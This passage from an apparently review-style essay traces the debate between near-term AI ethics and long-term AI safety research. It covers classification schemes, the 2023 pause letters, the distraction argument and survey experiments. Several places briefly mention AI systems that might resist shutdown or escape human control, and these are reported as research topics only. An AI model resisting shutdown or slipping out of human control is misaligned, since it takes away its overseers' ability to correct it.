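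They considered this upper-left area, the lasting effects of current systems, neglected. Their examples were entrenched inequality and how AI's need for data changes what people regard as private. People who think in terms of two labels expect research on current systems to be about immediate effects, and research on lasting effects to be about superintelligence.

How well these examples support the case depends on what "long-lasting" means, which Prunkl and Whittlestone did not specify. Suppose a biased lending program widens the wealth gap between two groups, and later reforms remove 2% of the remaining damage each year. After 50 years 36% of the damage is left, and after 200 years less than 2%. For most purposes that is a lasting harm, but not for someone concerned with the next million years, unless something prevented people from correcting the damage at all, such as a government that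 used the same technology to stay in power indefinitely. The neglected area might therefore contain urgent work for a historian of inequality but rather little for longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority.

Whittlestone pursued the subject with Clarke in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), which reviewed research on how AI might cause lasting changes in science, cooperation, power, values and the ways people come to know things. They wrote that it was far from clear how large these effects would be, how long they would last and whether they would be good or bad. Accounts of gradual catastrophe, which became more prominent later, also start from this part of the plot.

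### Four items from the 2015 lists

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* can be used to test the four dimensions, since Russell, Dewey and Tegmark sorted everything in it under just two headings. The table takes three items from the short-term part and one from the long-term part. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not classify these items themselves, so the entries are based on the document's wording and on how matters looked in early 2015.

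| Item and 2015 heading | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job automation (short-term) | From existing software to machines that can do almost any job | Immediate for some workers, lasting if most work disappears | High that some jobs would go, low on how many | From single trades to whole economies |
| Autonomous weapons (short-term) | Existing or close, though machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers | Immediate deaths, and perhaps a lasting change in how readily states fight | Fairly high on the technology, low on its effect on war | From one mistaken strike to a major war |
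| Privacy (short-term) | Existing | Immediate exposure, and perhaps a lasting change in what people expect to keep private | High on what machines could interpret, low on the lasting effects | Mild for most people, severe for some under a repressive state |
| Systems that accept shutdown (long-term) | Far beyond existing AI, though simple systems might show early signs of the problem | Date unknown, permanent if people lost control for good | Low | Up to human extinction |

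Privacy fits the short-term heading in terms of capabilities, since early versions of the technology already existed. But a reader who takes "short-term" to mean that the effects will soon pass has no reason to ask about lasting changes in people's expectations. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to move privacy, among other subjects, into the upper left of their plot.

The short-term heading obscures how much harm weapons could do. Russell and his co-authors included accidental war among the dangers. If it involved nuclear powers, such a war would be a catastrophe on the scale usually associated with long-term risks, and it would not require a machine with general intelligence.

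Job automation fits neither heading because it covers nearly the whole range of AI capabilities. Software that replaces some clerks is a short-term issue, while a life without work would require much more capable machines. Job automation was listed as a short-term issue in 2015, but in 2019 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh included wide-scale loss of jobs among the long-term issues, as Baum (2020) noted in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*. They classified it differently because they were considering a different part of the range.

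The label "long-term" best fits research on systems that accept shutdown, which falls near the long-term end of all four dimensions. Even for this research, the label could wrongly suggest that the work should wait.

Some of these placements depend on forecasts that people disputed in 2015. The surveys that Bostrom pooled were consistent with human-level machines arriving within a few years or only after several decades. If the early dates were right, the shutdown problem would have arrived before many of the changes in the labour market. Where job automation belongs depends on how far it goes, and where weapons belong depends on whether machines will learn to recognise civilians. The placement of privacy depends more on forecasts about people than on forecasts about AI, because nobody knew whether people would get used to surveillance or turn against it.

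Prunkl and Whittlestone admitted that any such placement involves assumptions about questions that lack good answers, and they hoped people would debate them. Opening these assumptions to debate is probably the most useful thing about their scheme. Two people who disagree over whether privacy is a short-term issue may find that they agree about cameras but disagree about whether lost privacy ever comes back.

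But a scheme with four sliding scales is harder to remember than one with two words. Within months, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, a digest of recent research, summarized *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* sympathetically. The summary called the divide artificial and criticized each group for taking a reductionist view of the other's work. Yet it also credited the paper with a "helpful distinction" between near-term issues, which are concrete and well understood, and long-term ones, which arise far in the future from much more advanced AI or have long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone had written those descriptions to show how other people used the terms, but the summary presented them as definitions, even though it agreed with the paper's criticism of the two categories.

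### Adding a medium term

Parson and colleagues added a third category to the distinction. They saw a wide gap between research on current applications and research on existential risk, and decided to work in it partly because fewer people were there and partly because it suited their knowledge of law and policy.

Parson and colleagues gave the medium term a boundary at each end. Near-term AI fits into decisions that identifiable people and organisations already make, for example by advising a doctor or replacing a driver. Medium-term AI operates on a larger scale, and might take over a familiar function so thoroughly that the people who used to make the decisions lose their power. It might also control something that no single actor controls now, such as a market, or do things that nobody has ever done. At the far end, medium-term AI is distinguished from long-term AI by remaining largely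 under human control. Their examples included AI that coordinates production across more of an economy than any company does, AI that carries out work of courts and legislatures, and much stronger tools of political influence. They accepted that the boundaries were "a bit diffuse".

Baum objected to both boundaries. Arguably, people were already using AI on a large scale, so scale did not clearly separate the medium term from the near term. Long-term AI might also stay under human control, and much of the research on it is about how to keep it there. If that research succeeded, a superintelligence that obeyed people would count as medium-term AI by the control criterion.

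Baum listed six ways to distinguish the terms: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He defined near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that exists or that developers have a clear path to building without a major breakthrough, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI was anything in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticised defining the two ends by different properties. Baum did so openly because he thought it matched common usage, though he noted that it had two odd results.

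His first example was the B-52H, an American bomber built in the 1960s that the air force planned to fly through the 2050s. If engineers installed a 2020 algorithm in it and left it there, near-term AI would remain in use for more than 30 years. But long-term AI might arrive within 25 years if the earliest forecasts were right.

The definitions can also overlap. If developers found a clear path to human-level AI using existing techniques, the system they were building would be both near-term and long-term, and there would be no medium term. Baum's scheme works only if human-level AI requires at least one more breakthrough, which people disagreed about.

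Baum mainly wanted the medium term to give presentists and futurists common ground. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" was that there is an intermediate period that matters from both perspectives. Presentists might care about it because the problems they study would continue into it, and futurists because people would design the first human-level AI during it. The alternative was a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. Baum thought the hypothesis more likely to hold if AI techniques and social issues changed little between the near term and the arrival of human-level AI. If human-level AI took another 500 years, he expected presentists to lose interest.

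Baum found the best support in institutions. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have kept their seats since 1945, even though they poorly reflect the present balance of power. New AI institutions might last as long, including an international panel that Canada and France were proposing, modeled on the one for climate change. The panel's early documents covered privacy, work and human rights but not general AI. Baum thought that people with long-term concerns could still take part and raise those concerns.

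The evidence was weaker on other questions. He was unsure whether AI developers could solve collective action problems, in which each project gains by cutting corners on safety but all lose if everyone does. He thought armed forces would stay involved with AI and might favour caution in peacetime. For companies, he thought much depended on whether research towards general AI would make money along the way, which would give them a financial reason to pursue it whether or not it served the public. He left this open in 2020, and the commercial success of general-purpose chatbots a few years later largely settled the question.

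Baum reached these judgements by asking what each side ought to find important, given its values. He said that the views of actual presentists and futurists mattered more, but he did not survey them. His results show only that a topic such as AI institutions could interest both sides.

A third definition used dates. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommended looking 5 to 15 years ahead because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is new, and once they can see those effects, it is often too late to change them. This range might be a "sweet spot", close enough to current trends for people to prepare and far enough off that the effects are not yet entrenched.

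This is a good reason to do such research, and Parson and colleagues described the same tension. As a classification, though, the medium term repeats the original problem. One definition relies on scale and human control, another on feasibility and capability, and the third on years, so people can disagree about whether something is medium-term for the same reasons they disagreed about "near-term". A third category also keeps everything on a single timeline. If a camera system from 2015 changes people's expectations of privacy for a century, the technology is near-term and its effects are long-term, so "medium-term" describes neither accurately.

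### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas were more interested in getting around the disagreement than in classifying it. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while she worked on the paper, and Maas was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They suspected that people exaggerated the differences between the two communities, but wanted a proposal that would work even if the differences were deep.

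Stix and Maas borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People make such an agreement when they support the same practical step for different reasons and leave that difference unresolved. For example, three judges with different theories of free speech might all rule that a city must allow a protest. Stix and Maas cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a landmark that such agreements had made possible.

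They set two conditions. The disagreement must be relatively intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to work through it. Both sides must also share a practical issue that urgently needs attention. If the disagreement is tractable, people should keep talking until they agree, and they also have time to do that if no shared issue is urgent.

Stix and Maas thought AI policy met the second condition because it was still new. Governments had not yet settled on how to describe the problems or which tools to use, and would become less flexible as interests hardened. In the meantime, public quarrels among researchers might lead officials to treat them as competing interest groups instead of a body of experts. Others might also organise faster and persuade governments to see AI mainly as an arms race.

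### Nanotechnology, DNA and missile defence

Stix and Maas used three historical cases to argue that unity gives experts more influence. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers split in public, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over whether machines could build things molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas argued that the dispute left the public with a caricature of the field, and that researchers missed a chance to promote responsible development together.

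In the other two cases, experts cooperated. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set common standards for work on recombinant DNA, and their openness helped start an informed public discussion. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists worked together to oppose missile defence systems. They kept to a few concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

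Three cases can't establish much, and Stix and Maas said only that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's troubles. The cases also don't match the proposal very well. The opponents of missile defence succeeded partly by spreading a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, so they agreed on a theory as well as a policy. The biologists at Asilomar shared a worry about dangerous organisms escaping. Both cases suggest that experts who agree have influence, but neither shows that experts can have as much influence when their reasons differ. The Universal Declaration is better evidence that they can.

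Another difficulty with the nanotechnology comparison is that Drexler and Smalley disagreed about what chemistry allows, which a joint policy would not have settled. Baum had already compared AI with nanotechnology to show how a field divides between mainstream and speculative work. Stix and Maas used the comparison to show the harm such a division does, which is harder to establish because nobody knows what policies a united field would have achieved.

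### Four candidate policies

Stix and Maas proposed four areas where the two communities might agree. In this table, the reasons for rules on military AI come from Baum's discussion of autonomous weapons, and the others are based on Stix and Maas's. The last column adds a detail that people with these reasons might disagree about.

| Policy | Reason from present harm | Reason from long-term risk | Detail that could divide supporters |
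|---|---|---|---|
| Caution in publishing research that others could misuse | Crime, disinformation and abuse of vulnerable people | Dangers from developing very advanced AI in the open | Whether outsiders may inspect an unpublished system for bias |
| International rules on military AI | Weapons that cannot tell civilians from soldiers | Arms races towards more capable AI | Whether to allow weapons that pass a test of accuracy |
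| Protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation | Citizens who cannot make informed decisions | A society too confused to deal with later dangers | Whether to concentrate on current tools or far more persuasive ones |
| Limits on hidden influence over behaviour | Surveillance and manipulation by companies and officials | One generation fixing its values on all later ones | Whether small companies need the same rules as governments |

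Stix and Maas noted that activists, lawyers and institutions with both short-term and long-term perspectives, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on military AI for years. This is the best evidence in their paper that the two communities could cooperate on AI policy, and a good test of how long such cooperation would last.

Suppose two groups campaign for a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets. One wants to protect civilians. The other fears that an arms race will push states into building ever more capable AI without enough care. Both can support the ban as long as all such weapons are bad at recognising civilians. Baum thought that near-term AI could not recognise them well enough and that medium-term AI might. If someone builds a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than human soldiers, the first group loses its reason for the ban and may even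 want armies to adopt the weapon. The second group has more reason to support the ban, because every army will want the weapon.

The agreement might also break down when the treaty is drafted. A ban on all autonomous weapons and a ban on inaccurate ones have the same effect at first, so the two groups could campaign for years without noticing that they wanted different treaties. Stix and Maas warned that agreements of this kind are potentially "brittle", because people who have not examined their disagreement do not know how far they agree.

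This was one of several limits they discussed after a reviewer asked about drawbacks. They described an incompletely theorized agreement as a stopgap, and warned that settling quickly on one policy might cut short a conversation that would have led both communities to prefer another. Their proposal could therefore work against Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice, which was to have that conversation. Agreeing before talking makes more sense for a rule that a regulator can revise the following year than for a treaty that will be hard to amend.

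Stix and Maas also acknowledged that others might dispute their two conditions, either by denying that AI policy was urgent or by thinking that the communities could resolve their differences with a little effort. Their own account leaves room for the second objection, since they considered many of the barriers to cooperation exaggerated. If the barriers are low, the disagreement may not be intractable enough to need a way round it. One barrier they thought exaggerated was the belief that it was too early for useful policy work on advanced AI, which they thought few people firmly held. They offered no survey to support this, and called their map of the disagreements a sketch that interviews or opinion surveys would improve.

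Finally, Stix and Maas worried about vague agreements, where people may think they have agreed on a policy when they have only agreed that developers should be responsible. They called this the worst of both worlds, because it discourages debate about principles and produces no action. They recommended tying every agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

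The 2015 open letter suggests that they were a little too critical of vagueness. It contained no policy and its supporters wanted different things, yet it helped to raise money for both short-term and long-term research. A research programme can act on a vague agreement by funding many projects for different reasons, but a legislature has to pass one text.

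## 2021–2025: does concern about the future distract from present harm?

Stix and Maas hoped that the two communities could support the same policies for different reasons. That takes some trust, and when their paper came out in 2021, a dispute at Google had just made many people in AI ethics more suspicious.

The dispute was about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of writing to predict text. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team. They argued that ever larger models used a great deal of energy and absorbed prejudices from the internet, and that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by probability, without regard to their meaning.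 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She left in December 2020; she said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later.

The paper warned that software designed to pass for human could bring "risk of extreme harms" (quoted in Willison, 2023), and it did not attack research into existential risk. But the affair added a grievance about power to an argument that had been about research topics. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists each camp's complaints about the other. One complaint from the ethics side was that companies had punished researchers for raising present harms and later invested in existential risk, or at least professed concern about it. Crawford had said in 2016 that superintelligence was getting attention that discrimination deserved.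 Critics now added that powerful people gained from that attention.

### The attack on longtermism

The philosopher Émile Torres made a related charge in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres began with a 2020 interview in which Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the San Juan conference, said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless warming ran out of control. Tallinn's claim fits the usual definition, since climate change could kill millions without ending humanity. Torres objected to ranking problems in a way that makes such a disaster look minor, and argued that this ranking served the preferences of elites.

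The ranking comes from multiplying a small probability by a very large population. If the future could contain 10 quadrillion people, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) called this false precision, because the calculation looks rigorous but conceals how little anyone knows about the future. It also described an "illusion of neutrality", in which preventing extinction can seem like a goal above politics because hardly anyone favours extinction. People who concentrate on that goal can then avoid arguing about who gains and loses from AI today. Stix and Maas had seen agreement without shared reasons as a way to get things done, but AlgorithmWatch worried that such agreement leaves out democratic debate.

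Gebru and Torres extended the critique in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that they connected to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence and traced back to eugenics. They also made an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a defined purpose, but a system meant to do anything has none, so nobody can show that it is safe. In the terms of the 2015 document, there is no requirement ψ to prove. Many safety researchers share that worry, so the two camps agree more about the engineering than about the history.

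Häggström called the historical part "grievance archaeology". He also accused Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat than discrimination. Their quotation left out the end of his sentence, where he said discrimination was happening now and needed urgent action. But Häggström accepted that Torres's suspicion had some support, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed safety in public while racing to build more capable systems.

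Few people can check a forecast about superintelligence themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe. The forecasters' interests are relevant to that decision, although the origins of an idea don't determine whether it is true.

### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. According to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others.

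The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support, and the four women who wrote that paper responded on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these. Axbom (2023) quotes them as saying they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation. Their position is summarised in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. It argues that the harms are already happening and result from the acts of people and corporations, so regulators should demand transparency and accountability from those companies and stop them from exploiting workers.

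This objection concerns control as well as timing. Hawking and his co-authors had distinguished the question of who controls AI from the question of whether anyone can. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues thought the first question was the one that mattered, and that talk of uncontrollable "digital minds" let companies avoid responsibility. A safety researcher could reply that a company should be just as accountable for a system it cannot control.

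In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the more practical objection that a pause on new models would do nothing about models already in use. Companies had trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and thought an appealing measure like a pause distracted people from such difficult policy debates.

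Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, does not clearly belong to either side. She co-wrote *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said AI could do this without reaching human-level intelligence, for instance by affecting decisions about nuclear war or climate change. In the same article, Mitchell said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

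Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not mean its authors endorsed the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called present and future harms "not mutually exclusive" and listed work on present harms that the institute had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. In 2015, Tegmark had himself called the Terminator scenario a distraction. He and his critics agreed that science fiction was misleading the public, but disagreed about which fears were science fiction.

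The argument was also about whom journalists listened to. Sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South, criticised the media on 8 May for relying on wealthy white men to explain AI's dangers, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). The experts wrote that people treated their concerns as negligible because those concerns were about "real and present danger and not science fiction".

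Three weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures, including those of Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis had not signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have stopped their own companies' work. The new statement did not commit them to any specific action, so it was easier to suspect them of signing it for show.

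*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected reactions to the statement. The legal scholar Ryan Calo said that if AI threatened humanity, it would be by worsening inequality, damaging the integrity of information and exploiting natural resources. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the statement "regulatory interference" and suggested it was an attempt to slow or misdirect the AI Act. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft as the real threats.

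In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as arguing that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for powerful AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate debate about regulation. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the editorial, notes that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

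Some people who worried about present harms also thought future harms deserved attention. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a statement on AI harms whose signatories included Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. Nelson shared the statement along with the view of a policy group she belonged to, which held that both present harms and uncertain future ones needed urgent attention.

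### The argument step by step

Most critics stated the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four steps.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People and institutions have limited attention, money and political will for AI's harms. | Empirical |
| Concern about future catastrophe takes up some of this. | Empirical |
| Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would. | Empirical |
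| The outcome is worse overall. | Partly moral, partly empirical |

The first two steps are easy to accept, but present harms do not necessarily lose as a result. Häggström pointed out that attention to one part of a subject can increase attention to the whole. Let T be the total attention that AI's effects on society receive, and s the share of it that goes to present harms:

attention to present harms = s × T

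Suppose total attention, T, starts at 100 units and the share going to present harms, s, is 80%, so present harms get 80 units. Stories about extinction then cut that share to 60%. If the total stays at 100, present harms get 60 units. If it rises to 133, they still get about 80, and if it rises to 150, they get 90. In that last case, a critic who notices that bias takes up less of the conversation and a safety researcher who notices more articles about bias could both be right.

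The final step depends mostly on whether the future danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, who had co-written the 2016 AI Now report, called it a "ghost story". If she is right, attention to it is wasted, even if other causes lose little as a result. If the danger is real, some loss to other causes may be worth accepting, provided the attention helps reduce the danger. Häggström complained that critics rarely explained why they thought the risk negligible. People's values also matter. Bristow and colleagues wrote that the safety side tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens.

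Häggström found the quarrel lopsided. He saw many calls for safety researchers to be quiet and hardly any for ethics researchers to do the same, and he said that his colleagues in safety almost never objected to AI ethics work itself. This may be partly because safety researchers already had more attention in 2023 and so had less need to ask others to give way. Bristow and colleagues also found cases in which people on the safety side had dismissed ethics subjects as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

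### Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction

Swoboda and colleagues examined a version of the argument about institutions. They are mostly philosophers, and they include Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the near-term and long-term labels in 2020, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It helps technology executives to dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
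- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment had risen, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives had dominated policy debates by playing down risks. They also considered whether companies were steering the debate, but Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggested that the company was quite worried about present embarrassments. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic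 risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument's claims were "largely unsupported". This doesn't mean the claims are false, and some of the evidence against them is thin too. One apology by Google is weak evidence of how companies lobby. The Californian veto stopped a bill about future dangers, but only after the legislature had spent time on it. Swoboda and colleagues also argued that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation, which is true unless a company expects the new rules to apply only to systems that nobody has built yet. They accepted that such rules could distract from present harms, but said that politicians had not taken that approach so far.

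They granted that there would be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might be a high priority for one kind of risk and useless for another. A reader of Friedrich's survey, discussed below, gave a sharper example. Some people worried about catastrophe wanted only a few companies to develop advanced AI, to make a race less likely, but concentrating power this way could make present harms worse. More total attention won't help in such a case, because the two sides want opposite policies.

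### The survey experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the largest direct test of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

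The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, which covered either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

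The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument held for individual readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The researchers corrected their significance levels because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would have appeared significant by chance.

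| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

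Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact points towards distraction, and its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, but it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and everyone rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The article's title is firmer than these mixed results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and the University of Zurich quotes Hoes saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

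Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Crawford and later critics feared that the public was worrying about existential risks instead of immediate harms, but these participants mostly were not.

The ratings leave out much of what the critics meant by distraction. Participants could give every danger a ten, but an editor has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. The questions also reminded everyone about immediate harms, so the experiment could not detect whether people who read only about extinction at home fail to think of biased software at all. And reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than the months of coverage in 2023.

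A much smaller survey had suggested the same thing. In *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who worried about one tended to worry about the other (a correlation of 0.28). People who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias and somewhat more supportive of policies against it. With so few participants, the difference in policy support could easily be noise.

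Safety advocates welcomed the Zurich result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but objected to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, read the result more carefully and still described the matter as contested in September 2026. It said the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasted them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argued that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

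*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, cited Hoes and Gilardi but argued that AI risk campaigners who want public pressure should begin with problems people already recognise. Focus groups in July and August 2026 support this advice. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that worked with men and women on both the left and the right began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to emerging ones and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small and measure reactions to a message rather than later behaviour, but these participants did not seem to find it hard to combine concern about present and future harms.

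### Money, news and laws

Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret, because we can't know how 2023 would have gone without the open letters. Häggström and Swoboda et al. both pointed out that AI ethics organisations did well that year. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, it gave the league $1.33 million for three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Google searches for most of the leading critics and their organisations held steady or increased.

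These figures make it unlikely that extinction talk caused support for work on present harms to collapse, but they do not rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI in general, and the critics might have gained even more without the competition. The comparison also covers only a few well-known organisations, so it would not include a junior researcher who could not get a grant.

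Critics have complained about distraction in media coverage more than researchers have measured it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But to test the distraction argument, researchers would also have to count stories about present harms and check whether they became rarer than they would otherwise have been. Krakovna had already conceded in 2018 that the two subjects competed for media attention.

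Lawmakers continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Friedrich noted that some members of the European Parliament wrote their own version of the pause letter while expressing doubts about existential risk, and he thought this might have sped up the AI Act. If so, concern about the distant future helped to pass a law that deals largely with present uses. Britain's AI summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better, since it emphasised extreme risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it would not rule out catastrophe.

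Experts had not settled on one kind of danger either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If talk of extinction had crowded out experts' other concerns, their choices would probably have been much less evenly spread.

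### Evaluating a risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher thought the two sides were often answering different questions. Evaluating a risk means estimating how likely something is and how bad it would be. The politics of risk concerns the effects of talking about it, including who gains influence, which problems stop getting attention and what kind of future comes to seem normal. Hinton was mainly evaluating the risk, while Bryson's remark about regulatory interference was about its politics. A company could have selfish motives for warning about superintelligence whether or not the danger was real, so evidence on one question would not settle the other.

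Sætra and Danaher recommended evaluating AI risks with methods that companies already use, such as a risk matrix, which sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rated extinction as low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower overall impact. A manager can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else or terminate the activity that causes it. The pause letter asked companies to take the last option, at least for a while. A government might also acknowledge the risk of extinction and tolerate it for now. Sætra and Danaher compared the situation to that of a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a time when its whole business may no longer be viable. Its executives would not normally treat work on one problem as a distraction from the other.

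The matrix works best with reasonable estimates. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, enough to outweigh almost anything else on the chart. The conclusion then depends on whether 0.1% is a sensible estimate or a made-up one. Critics who think it is made up will not accept the method just because insurers and oil companies use it.

Sætra and Danaher noted that some scholars regard risk as socially constructed, and that choosing which dangers to measure is already a political act. They doubted that people who see longtermism as a descendant of eugenics would agree to fill in a matrix. Bender had said that those concerned with existential risk were "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher still saw a slim chance of a truce on matters such as audits of algorithms and military AI, similar to the agreements Stix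 and Maas had proposed. Their own distinction is useful mainly because it helps people see which argument they are having, and so notice when a reply misses the point, as when a safety researcher answers "this helps the companies" with a probability, or a critic answers a probability with a remark about billionaires.

### Objections to both labels

By this time many people on both sides disliked the words used to describe them. Bristow and colleagues objected that "short-term" can belittle people who work on discrimination and inequality by suggesting that they are short-sighted. They also considered the term inaccurate, because these problems will be around for the foreseeable future. Some families have already faced prejudice for generations.

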